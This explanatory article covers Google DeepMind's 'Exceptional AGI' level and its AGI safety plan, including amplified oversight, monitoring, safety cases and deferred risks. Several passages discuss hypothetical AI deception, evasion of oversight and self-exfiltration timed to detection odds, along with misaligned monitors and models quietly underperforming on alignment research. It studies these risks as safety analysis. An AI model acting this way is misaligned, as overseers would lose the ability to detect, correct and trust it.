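# The "Exceptional AGI" level in Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety

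## What is "Exceptional AGI", and where does the definition come from?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Researchers have never agreed on how wide the range must be or how well the system must perform. Some have applied the term to chatbots that existed in 2023, others only to machines that would outperform nearly every professional. "Exceptional AGI" is one of the more demanding definitions. It is Level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 that researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2023. In 2025 the laboratory chose it as the level of capability to consider when planning for the dangers of advanced AI.

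*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper with thirty authors, was published in April 2025. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans to build AGI while avoiding "severe harm", which they define as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They concentrate on two sources of severe harm: misuse, where a person sets out to do damage with the system, and misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They call their approach a roadmap and not a solution.

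Google DeepMind defines an Exceptional AGI as a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. This short definition appears in the extended abstract and the introduction. Section 3.3, which discusses how soon such a system might arrive, adds that the range includes "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as picking up an unfamiliar skill or noticing when to ask for help. A system that equals the best tax lawyers, translators and programmers on everything its training covered, but cannot learn new procedures, would meet the short definition but not the longer one.

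The long wording is probably the better one to use, since it follows the 2023 scale almost word for word and the short one looks like an abridgement. The difference matters somewhat, because Shah and colleagues postpone addressing the risk that an AI's goals might drift as it learns while in use, partly because they judge current systems to be weak at this kind of learning.

### The Levels of AGI

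The scale comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, first posted in November 2023 and later presented at a machine-learning conference. Two of its eight authors, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, also co-wrote the 2025 safety paper. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI and similar ideas, including the Turing test. All nine stressed generality to some degree, but some didn't specify how well the system had to perform.

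So Morris and colleagues split the two. Performance is depth, meaning how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality is breadth, the range of tasks on which it reaches the required depth. A chess program is deep and narrow, and a chatbot of 2023 was broad and shallow. The levels measure depth:

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
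| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults or higher | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults or higher | DALL-E 2, an image generator |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults or higher | Deep Blue (chess) and AlphaGo (Go) |
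| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Each level also has a general version, for systems that reach the same depth over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Breadth has only two settings, narrow and general. The general version of Level 1 is "Emerging AGI", where Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023, and that of Level 5 is artificial superintelligence. Exceptional AGI is the general version of Level 4. Deep Blue has Level 4 depth but is narrow, so it is not AGI.

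The line between Levels 4 and 5 is less clear than the table suggests. Shah and colleagues cite Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov as an early case of superhuman performance, yet the scale they adopt puts Deep Blue at Level 4, one step below Superhuman. This is possibly because Deep Blue lost a game to Kasparov in that match, as AlphaGo did to Lee Sedol in 2016. If Level 5 means that no human can match the machine, a lost game counts against it. Later chess engines clearly meet that standard. Shah and colleagues report a rating of 3643 for the best engine in 2024, compared with a human record of 2882, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of 98.8%.

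Morris and colleagues also drew up six principles for a good definition of AGI, and some of these determine what Level 4 requires. They define AGI by capabilities, not processes, so a system need not be conscious or think like a human. They exclude physical tasks because robotics lags behind the rest of the field and they see no reason to withhold the label "AGI" until it catches up. An Exceptional AGI could therefore fail a test for AGI proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. They include metacognitive tasks because, in their view, a system that cannot learn new tasks is not general.

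They also rate a system's potential rather than its deployment. A system that can do the work of the best lawyers has reached the level even if it has never been released and no court would let it practise. If AGI were defined by the jobs it had replaced, whether a system qualified would depend on law and public acceptance as well as on its abilities. But rating potential can overstate what ordinary users get. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most people did not know how to word their requests.

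### Two rules that raise the bar

Two rules in the scale make its "99th percentile" threshold much harder to meet than scoring in the top 1% on an exam.

At every level that uses percentiles, Morris and colleagues compare the system only with adults who have the skill in question, which sets a higher bar than comparing it with all adults. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 adults play chess. To reach the 99th percentile of all adults, a program has to be about as good as the tenth-best player, a decent amateur. To reach the 99th percentile of players, it has to match the best of the hundred. The gap is wider for rarer skills. Hardly anyone can read a chest X-ray, so a first-year radiology trainee would count as exceptional compared with the general public, but a system compared with radiologists has to outperform 99 in 100 of them.

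The 99th percentile represents quite different levels of skill from task to task, because it depends on who counts as having the skill. Morris and colleagues give the example of writing in English, where the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in the language. A writer at the 99th percentile of that group is presumably very good, but would not stand out among published novelists. Radiology has no similar group of casual practitioners to lower the standard.

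The other rule is that a rating is based on a system's minimum performance over most tasks, not its average or peak. A system that beats 99.9% of skilled people at mathematics and about 55% of them at nine other tasks is at Level 2, and further progress in mathematics will not raise its rating. Morris and colleagues applied this rule to the chatbots of September 2023, which they judged Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, and so Level 1 overall.

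The word "most" allows a system to be weak at a few tasks and still qualify, though Morris and colleagues did not specify how many. The definition also sets no upper limit on performance. An Exceptional AGI could be superhuman at many tasks, and probably would be, given how uneven AI systems' abilities have been so far.

The two rules together set a standard that no human being meets. A rough calculation, which appears in neither paper, indicates how far short people fall. If ten skills were statistically independent, the chance that one person was at or above the 99th percentile in all ten would be 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. About eight billion people are alive, which is fewer than 10^10.

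People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, and the figure is very sensitive to this correlation. If the ten skills followed normal distributions and every pair correlated at 0.5, the chance would rise to about one in 100,000, or tens of thousands of people worldwide. Weaker correlations raise it much less. In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac simulated three traits that matter to employers (intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability) and found that fewer than 85 people per million are exceptional in all three. The only sizeable correlation among these traits is 0.42, between conscientiousness and emotional stability, and intelligence is almost unrelated to either.

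Statistics alone, then, do not show that such a person is impossible. The better argument is that nobody lives long enough to join the top 1% of radiologists, patent lawyers, structural engineers and Japanese translators, since each comparison group consists of people who already have the skill, often after years of training. A system that performed at that level in all four fields would be more like a large, well-chosen staff than an individual expert.

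### From "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional"

In 2023, Level 4 was called "Virtuoso". Shah and colleagues renamed it "Exceptional" in April 2025, explaining in the sixth footnote of the safety paper that the new name better captures the level. They attributed the term to Morris and colleagues, but the paper they cited still used "Virtuoso AGI". Morris and colleagues adopted the new name in the fifth version of their paper, posted on 24 September 2025, and credited the safety paper in a footnote.

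The threshold did not change, so anything written about Virtuoso AGI before 2025 applies unchanged to Exceptional AGI. Neither footnote explains the name change further. Perhaps it was made because "virtuoso" suggests someone brilliant at one instrument, which is nearly the opposite of what the minimum rule requires.

### Lower bars and a rival one

Google DeepMind announced the safety paper on 2 April 2025 in a blog post that defines AGI differently. The post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), describes AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Its four authors also co-wrote the paper. They do not specify which humans they mean, but the natural reading is ordinary competent ones. On that reading, a system that did better than 60% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks would be AGI by the post's definition but two levels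 below Exceptional AGI.

This difference matters to anyone who quotes the company's expectations. According to the post, AGI could arrive "within the coming years". In the paper, Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, and they define a short timeline as one in which Exceptional AGI arrives before the end of the decade. Calling that plausible is a much bolder claim than the post's, and someone who read only the post would miss it.

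The post's wording comes close to Level 2, "Competent AGI", which requires only 50th-percentile performance among skilled adults. Morris and colleagues thought this level probably best matched many existing definitions, including Legg's from the 2000s, which described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg co-wrote the Levels paper, the safety paper and the blog post, so the two thresholds come from overlapping groups of authors. Morris and colleagues expected that Level 2 might already bring rapid social change, but they associated most worries about extreme risks with Levels 4 and 5.

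OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues judged that this threshold of replacing human labour fits Exceptional AGI better than the levels below. The match is loose because the charter, like the blog post, doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. If they are average workers, something near Level 2 might be enough, but if they are the people an employer would most like to hire, Level 4 is about right.

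The two definitions also measure different things. The charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, while Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, because people may choose to limit the autonomy of even a very capable system. They also objected to measuring AGI by economic value, because this may miss abilities that do not always have a clear price, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, and because it seems to require that somebody first deploy the system. Under their definition, a system could reach Level 4 in a laboratory before it had any economic value.

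OpenAI has lately said less about its own threshold for AGI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by the company's chief executive, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define the term.

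## Why did Google DeepMind use this level, and what does it do in the plan?

Shah and colleagues ask readers to imagine Level 4, Exceptional AGI, only "for illustrative purposes", as a concrete example of the kind of system they have in mind. Google DeepMind's plan does not depend on anyone noticing that an AI system has reached that level. As the paper's introduction points out, different severe harms need different capabilities, so no single level marks the point where AI becomes dangerous. A system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen must know biology and laboratory practice, and one that shuts down a power grid must be good at hacking, but neither has to understand tax law.

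Shah and colleagues use the Exceptional AGI level in the extended abstract to separate the risks the plan covers from those it leaves for later, such as the novel risks of superintelligence. They also use it to define what it would mean for powerful AI to arrive soon. If they had chosen Level 2, where a system only has to match the median skilled adult, they could have relied much more on human experts to check its work, but they would probably have had to be ready sooner.

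### The reason for choosing Level 4

Shah and colleagues justify the choice in one sentence, saying that Morris and colleagues had identified this level as the threshold at which many concerns about the most severe risks are likely to emerge. This simplifies the source a little, since Morris and colleagues named Levels 4 and 5 together. They reasoned that a system able to outperform its human operators at a broad range of tasks might also deceive them to pursue a goal its designers had specified badly.

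They also expected fully autonomous AI agents, the top step on their separate autonomy scale, to become possible at about Level 4. They gave misalignment and the concentration of power as example risks. The safety plan addresses misalignment, but Shah and colleagues leave out "structural risks", meaning harms that arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems. Much of the worry about concentrated power would probably fall into that category.

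All of this was a judgement, since Morris and colleagues did not measure the level at which deception or loss of control begins. They could hardly have done so in 2023, because by their own rating no general system had got past Level 1. The reasoning is also open to doubt. To deceive an operator, a system needs to be good at persuasion and at working out when it is being watched, but it does not need to be in the top 1% at most other things, so it might become dangerous in this way well before Level 4.

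### A date to prepare for

The level's first practical use is in forecasting. People who predict "AGI" often mean different things by it, so Shah and colleagues included Exceptional AGI in their definition of "short timelines" to specify what they were forecasting before they discussed dates.

Google DeepMind calls the arrival of Exceptional AGI (Level 4) this decade plausible but gives no probability, and "plausible" could mean fairly low odds. The forecasts it reviews include one from 2022 by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who put the chance of "transformative AI", with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, at 15% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. That is a stricter standard than Level 4, which leaves out physical tasks and ignores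 cost, so the same researchers would presumably expect an Exceptional AGI sooner. None of the forecasts in the review uses the Level 4 definition, so the discussion of timelines is only loosely tied to that level.

The other support for short timelines comes from trends in the inputs to AI. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models had grown fourfold a year for 14 years, and that better algorithms doubled the effect of a given amount of computing about every eight months. They find it plausible that both trends will continue for five more years. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, this would mean a factor of about 1,000 from computing power and about 180 from algorithms, or some 185,000 together. Growth on that scale makes large gains in ability likely. But Shah and colleagues have no formula that converts computing power into percentiles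 of skilled adults, so whether those gains would amount to Level 4 is again a matter of judgement.

A modest chance that an Exceptional AGI will arrive by 2030 may be enough to plan around. If one could arrive that soon, a developer needs safety measures it can put in place at short notice. Shah and colleagues call this an "anytime" approach, and it favours techniques that fit into the way companies already train and run their models. The plan therefore mostly leaves out slower research that might one day offer stronger guarantees, such as formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a system has certain properties.

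Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on when Exceptional AGI arrives. If it is twenty years away, a company that spends most of its effort on quick measures may neglect the research that would have helped it most. Shah and colleagues accept that slower work deserves investment, but they don't think it should be the main defence for a company at the frontier. That seems right given the stakes, because having no defence when one is needed is worse than wasting some effort by preparing too early.

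### How a definition became a prediction

In the version of the paper on the preprint server arXiv, the phrase "the development of an Exceptional AGI before the end of the current decade" is part of the definition of short timelines. Some press reports quoted the paper as anticipating an Exceptional AGI this decade, but the authors call the true date highly uncertain.

Other coverage differed in how certain it made AGI by 2030 sound. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, called it "a possibility", which matches the paper. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, wrote that AGI "could arrive" by then, but the headline presented this as a forecast. The headline also described a weaker system, one that matches ordinary human skill rather than the top 1% of specialists.

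### Checking work that people cannot judge alone

The level also defines the problem that the safety research has to solve, which is that people cannot reliably judge an Exceptional AGI's work without help. Most of the plan for misalignment starts from this problem.

This does not quite follow from the definition. A system exactly at the 99th percentile of radiologists is no better than the top 1% of them, and a hospital could in principle hire one of those radiologists to check its readings. But a developer would need such experts in every field in which the system worked, and they would have to read as fast as it wrote. The system would probably also be better than any of them at some tasks. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge how good one of AlphaGo's moves is.

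Google DeepMind's answer is amplified oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge the outputs of a more capable AI system. It aims for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to consider it. In one version, developers train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. Suppose one copy writes 5,000 lines of software for a bank and leaves in a flaw that exposes customers' accounts. The judge would probably miss the flaw when checking the whole program. But if the other copy identifies the faulty line and supplies an input that makes the program leak data, the judge can check that claim by running the input.

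One weakness of the method is that people may be systematically wrong even about the simple questions left to them. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling any such errors and correcting for them. They also acknowledge serious theoretical difficulties in the worst case, but they expect overseers to cope with a system "moderately" more capable than themselves, even if the same methods would fail against a superintelligence.

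Level 4 suits such a method because unaided people would fail to oversee a system at that level, but people with AI assistance might succeed. However, a system might qualify as an Exceptional AGI and still be far better than its overseers at software security, for example. "Moderately" would then understate the gap that matters most.

Stronger systems also make it harder to use the simplest argument for safety, which is that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, because it fails the relevant tests. Shah and colleagues consider this argument appropriate for the models of early 2025 but warn that it "may stop applying soon". It would be very hard to sustain for an Exceptional AGI, which would match leading specialists at most non-physical tasks, a category that includes hacking and planning.

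The developer then needs a harder argument. One option is to show that monitoring would catch a harmful action in time to stop it. Testers can check this by prompting or retraining the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the real damage and seeing whether the defences hold. The developer also has to rule out the possibility that the monitoring AI systems would fail to report harmful actions because they are misaligned too. Another option is to argue that training gave the model the intended goals, but it is unclear how to show that training covered enough of the situations the model will meet in use. The most convincing argument would come from understanding the model's internal workings well enough to certify its behaviour, but Shah and colleagues think the field is far from being able to do this.

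### What actually triggers protective measures

Decisions about real models follow Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of rules built around Critical Capability Levels. The company published the first version in May 2024 and lists version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, as the latest. None of the levels mentions AGI. The framework governs when the company must act, and its footnotes refer to the 2025 safety paper for the safeguards, so the paper describes much of what the company would do.

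To set a Critical Capability Level, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for each. The definition of Exceptional AGI is based on how well people perform and doesn't mention harm.

A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. In AI research, a model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Google DeepMind recommends much stronger security against theft for models at this level, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to quickly build far more capable models.

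The company tests models for signs that they are approaching a level, and it sets "alert thresholds" below each one to leave a margin. When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the level and draw up a response. Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company may release it only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The same condition applies to high-risk uses inside the company of models that reach the research levels. If a model reaches none of the levels, the company applies the argument from inability and treats the risk as acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute much to severe harm.

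Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch significant risks below the severe threshold. One covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. A system could reach this level while performing far below the 99th percentile at most tasks, so Google DeepMind now watches for misalignment at a point that may come well before the AGI level Morris and colleagues associated with misalignment.

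The company's reports on individual models follow the same structure. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against the critical levels for each kind of misuse. It also assesses the model, under the heading "loss of control", against the critical levels for AI research and the tracked level for misalignment.

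Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research from Gemini 4 Argon. AI was automating some components of the work, but humans remained involved. This finding bears on another of the framework's levels, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", which a model reaches when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. The wording is odd for a safety threshold because the level is met only after the acceleration has happened, so any warning has to come from the alert threshold below it. The company may also draw on records of its own research progress when it assesses this level, which is sensible because few outsiders could put more effort into speeding up AI research than Google does.

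### Should policy refer to AGI at all?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that policy should be based on specific dangerous abilities rather than an AGI threshold. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

The rules of the Levels of AGI strengthen their case. Under the minimum rule, a model could be better than any human at breaking into computers and still be at Level 2. A government that required safeguards only from Level 4 would not require them for that model. A rule based on the level could also lead to the opposite, less worrying mistake. It would treat two Level 4 systems alike even if one of them were weak at the few tasks that matter for making weapons.

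The objection mostly doesn't apply to Google DeepMind's own practice. Shah and colleagues agree that different harms require different capabilities, and the company ties its safeguards to specific capabilities. Other developers do the same. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published safety policies and lists thresholds for specific capabilities among the elements they share.

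However, it is hard to define levels for specific abilities without including some general ability. To replace any team of AI researchers at Google, a model would have to write software, design experiments, interpret results and learn new methods as the field changed. That range is narrower than Level 4's, since it excludes fields such as radiology and patent law, but it still covers several abilities. The level for stealth and situational awareness also covers skills that would be useful in almost any harmful plan. A list of separate abilities works fairly well for misuse, because someone can describe the attack in advance, but misalignment is harder to divide up because a system with its own aims could use anything it was good at.

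A list can also be incomplete, because Google DeepMind can set a level only for a path to harm that somebody has foreseen. The company describes its own level for harmful manipulation as exploratory. Shah and colleagues also raise the possibility that dangerous abilities could emerge from several easily reproduced components working together. Safeguards on a single component would then achieve little, since an attacker could rebuild it without them. A developer could treat reaching a general level such as Exceptional AGI as a reason to look again for dangers missing from its list, though Google DeepMind does not use the level that way.

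The framework leaves the policy side of the objection largely unanswered because it is a set of rules a company wrote for itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April 2026 update, welcomed the tracked levels and the higher security standard but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. For example, when Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse level, it may consider that a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, since its own release would add little risk. If every company reasons this way, each can be right about its own model while protection across the industry falls to the level of the least careful developer.

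## Which dangers does the plan leave for later, and is that safe?

Shah and colleagues built their plan around dangers they could foresee in early 2025 and left others for later research. These include goal drift, in which an AI system's aims change as it learns during use, and the novel risks of superintelligence and of systems that edit their own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Whether this is safe depends mainly on whether researchers would see these dangers coming and have time to respond.

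### Acting before the evidence is in

For most risks of a new technology, Shah and colleagues favour a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". A company releases its product in stages, watches for trouble through monitoring and incident reports, and fixes what goes wrong. Rules written before anyone knows how a technology will fail can backfire, because they may be expensive without preventing much harm. Shah and colleagues cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

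This strategy doesn't work for severe harm, since the first incident could itself be catastrophic. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this by detonating one, so they had to rule it out by calculation.

But early precautions are based on limited evidence, and researchers may spend years on measures that turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary. Following the first International AI Safety Report, Shah and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They respond by sorting risks by how foreseeable the underlying capability is. If they can see how current methods might produce it, they work on safeguards now. Otherwise they wait, because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise, and because the worry may prove unfounded. For example, someone who planned for advanced AI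 in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory, would probably have prepared for systems that learn by playing games, and much of that work would not have suited chatbots.

### What the plan covers and what it defers

| Capability or danger | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, reasoning models and agents | Covered | The same defences apply, though agents need tighter control over their tools |
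| Concepts that unaided people do not easily understand | Covered | AI-assisted overseers should cope with a moderately stronger system |
| AI that does research much as people do | Covered | Sabotaged research is one more form of misalignment |
| Goal drift | Deferred | Models seem to learn too weakly during use |
| AI that edits its own weights | Deferred | Not expected in the foreseeable future |
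| Novel risks of superintelligence | Deferred | Nobody yet knows which capabilities would cause them |

The boundary between the two groups does not follow Level 4. The plan goes beyond that level by covering concepts that even the best specialists would struggle to understand, but it falls short of the level on learning. The longer definition of Exceptional AGI includes learning new skills, but Shah and colleagues say their approach does not address strong in-context learning that produces novel concepts, which they describe as "a capability that humans possess". In-context learning means picking something up from the material in front of the model, without any change to its weights. A system that learned unfamiliar subjects as well as the best human students would fit the definition of Exceptional AGI and have the ability that makes goal drift a concern.

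### Would the deferred dangers show themselves first?

The argument for waiting relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capability will not jump sharply when computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. Shah and colleagues allow for some surprises, as long as these are rare, fairly small and confined to narrow skills. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still fail at a complex attack because it planned badly.

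Their first piece of evidence is a search by Grace and colleagues for sudden leaps in the history of other technologies. Grace and colleagues found several worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but still judged such a leap in AI fairly unlikely. When thousands of researchers work on something, they divide it into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks.

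The evidence from AI itself is mixed. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power the model required. Owen extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 points. An error that large could mean forecasting that a model will usually fail when it will usually succeed, so "predictable" overstates the accuracy of these forecasts.

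Performance on individual tasks improves less smoothly. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy rose from chance level to more than 90% in one step, such as GPT-3's on a set of mathematical word problems. In their examples, training compute had risen about tenfold, and smaller steps might have shown gradual improvement.

The way researchers score a test can also create an apparent jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will score about 11%. At 90% per symbol it will score about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is only partly reassuring, because the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters. For example, someone breaking into a bank's network needs every step to work.

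The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, praises the paper for stating its assumptions openly but finds the assumption of gradual progress frightening. Mowshowitz agrees that planning mostly for gradual progress is reasonable, but objects that a smooth rise in ability can still lead to a sudden change in behaviour once a new strategy becomes worth trying. For example, a misaligned system that wants to copy itself out of the company's computers has good reason to behave if it would be caught nine times in ten, or even seven. At one in ten it might act, and people who had watched only its behaviour would have seen no warning.

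Google DeepMind's tests, which use harmless substitutes for real damage, are a partial answer because they measure the ability directly, and they should work unless the model hides what it can do. Shah and colleagues call threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps, but expect them to matter little because other technologies also have thresholds and have rarely jumped. That comparison is a weak reply to Mowshowitz's version of the problem, because no earlier technology could hide its abilities from the people testing it.

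Mowshowitz also wants at least a rough plan for a sudden jump in capabilities that settles in advance who may raise the alarm and what happens next, because there would be strong pressure not to stop. Shah and colleagues think emergency efforts could handle an occasional surprise but could not be sustained as a general strategy. They do not explain what such an effort would involve, and filling this gap would take little work compared with most of the research they propose.

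### Aligned systems that align their successors

Shah and colleagues propose aligning superintelligence through "bootstrapping". They expect automated researchers to take over much of the research before any superintelligence exists. People would align an early generation of these systems, which would then design and align a more capable generation better than people could. Repeating this process enough times might lead to an aligned superintelligence that no human had to align directly.

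The method works only if the early systems are aligned. The plan's second line of defence, which includes monitoring and access controls, is meant to prevent severe harm from a misaligned model, but Shah and colleagues concede that a model kept from doing damage may still not "try its best" at alignment. For example, such a model might propose a novel training method and report that it removes deceptive behaviour from its successor. Human supervisors may be unable to tell whether the method removes the deception or merely hides it better.

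Mowshowitz thinks alignment is close to the worst task to give an AI, because it requires both very good alignment and a deep understanding of almost everything, but he sees no practical alternative. Other critics have pressed Rohin Shah for a plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah, speaking for himself and not necessarily for the company, replied that it makes little sense to "have a plan" in the way they meant. He would instead keep forecasting capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. When one critic argued that projects like Apollo probably had early roadmaps of the core problems and possible solutions, Shah answered that by this standard the 2025 paper was also a roadmap.

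Shah also thinks that the paper's defences against misalignment could scale to superintelligence, and recalls that its phrase "novel risks from superintelligence" referred to dangers other than misalignment. He sounds more hopeful than the paper, which expresses doubts about overseeing a superintelligence. The two views are compatible if each overseer is an AI only slightly weaker than the system it checks, but then the outcome depends even more on bootstrapping.

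A common worry is that people will get only one try at building a safe superintelligence, because one that went wrong could stop them from correcting it. Shah accepts a version of this. At some point, methods that worked on AI systems unable to take over must also work on systems that could. Shah thinks that step is much smaller than the one from Gemini 3, Google's leading model in late 2025, to superintelligence. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to proceed by small steps. But the methods could still fail at that step, because nobody can fully rehearse it.

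### Can safety research keep up?

Approximate continuity does not limit how fast AI improves in calendar time. If AI systems start doing AI research, research effort could grow enormously in a few months, and capability could rise sharply while staying on trend relative to effort. Shah and colleagues therefore make their argument conditional on safety research accelerating too. They expect AI to speed up capability and safety research at roughly similar rates in the near term, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. They make no prediction for the longer term.

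The condition now matters in practice. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to internal data concluded that Anthropic's Claude models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this conclusion rests on benchmark scores, which were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration from its own Gemini 4 Argon.

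A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms, so doubling it through research alone means improving algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

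pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, progressing two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that about ten times as much labour is needed.

Safety research may not gain as much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models, including tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful. Designing evaluations is a large part of safety research.

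As a rough illustration, if half the time spent on safety research goes to judgement that AI does not speed up, and the other half of the work becomes ten times faster, safety research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. That is nearly enough to keep up if capabilities progress doubles in speed. But however fast the second half becomes, the overall speed can at most double, so safety would fall behind if capabilities accelerated further. Capabilities research also needs judgement and faces the same kind of limit, but its results are often easier to check automatically, so the part that AI cannot speed up may be smaller.

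Anthropic's case also shows that a danger can be hard to see in time, even when people have expected it for years. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and waiting for evidence is a less attractive policy when that evidence may stay inside one company.

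### Superintelligence from many copies

Google DeepMind returned to the subject of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which examines how AI might progress beyond the human level. Three of its fourteen authors, Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, also worked on the safety paper.

They define AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is Level 2, "Competent AGI", rather than Level 4. Their superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. That is a higher bar than Level 5, which compares the system with individuals. An Exceptional AGI would fall in the wide gap between their two terms.

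One of the routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe needs no system above Level 2. They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). At that rate, a company able to run 1,000 artificial researchers could run a million three years later, even if no individual system had improved. The copies could work very fast, share what they learned and coordinate more easily than people in a large organisation. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence. They leave open how many kinds of problem such groups could solve, and whether near-identical copies would gain much from working together.

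This route makes it riskier to leave the dangers of superintelligence for later. The group's ability might grow smoothly with computing power, as the continuity assumption requires, while tests on a single copy showed no change. The growth could also happen quickly, because Genewein and colleagues think a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work. The safety plan would still apply to each copy, but it would mostly not cover harms that arose only from the interaction of many copies, because Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks.

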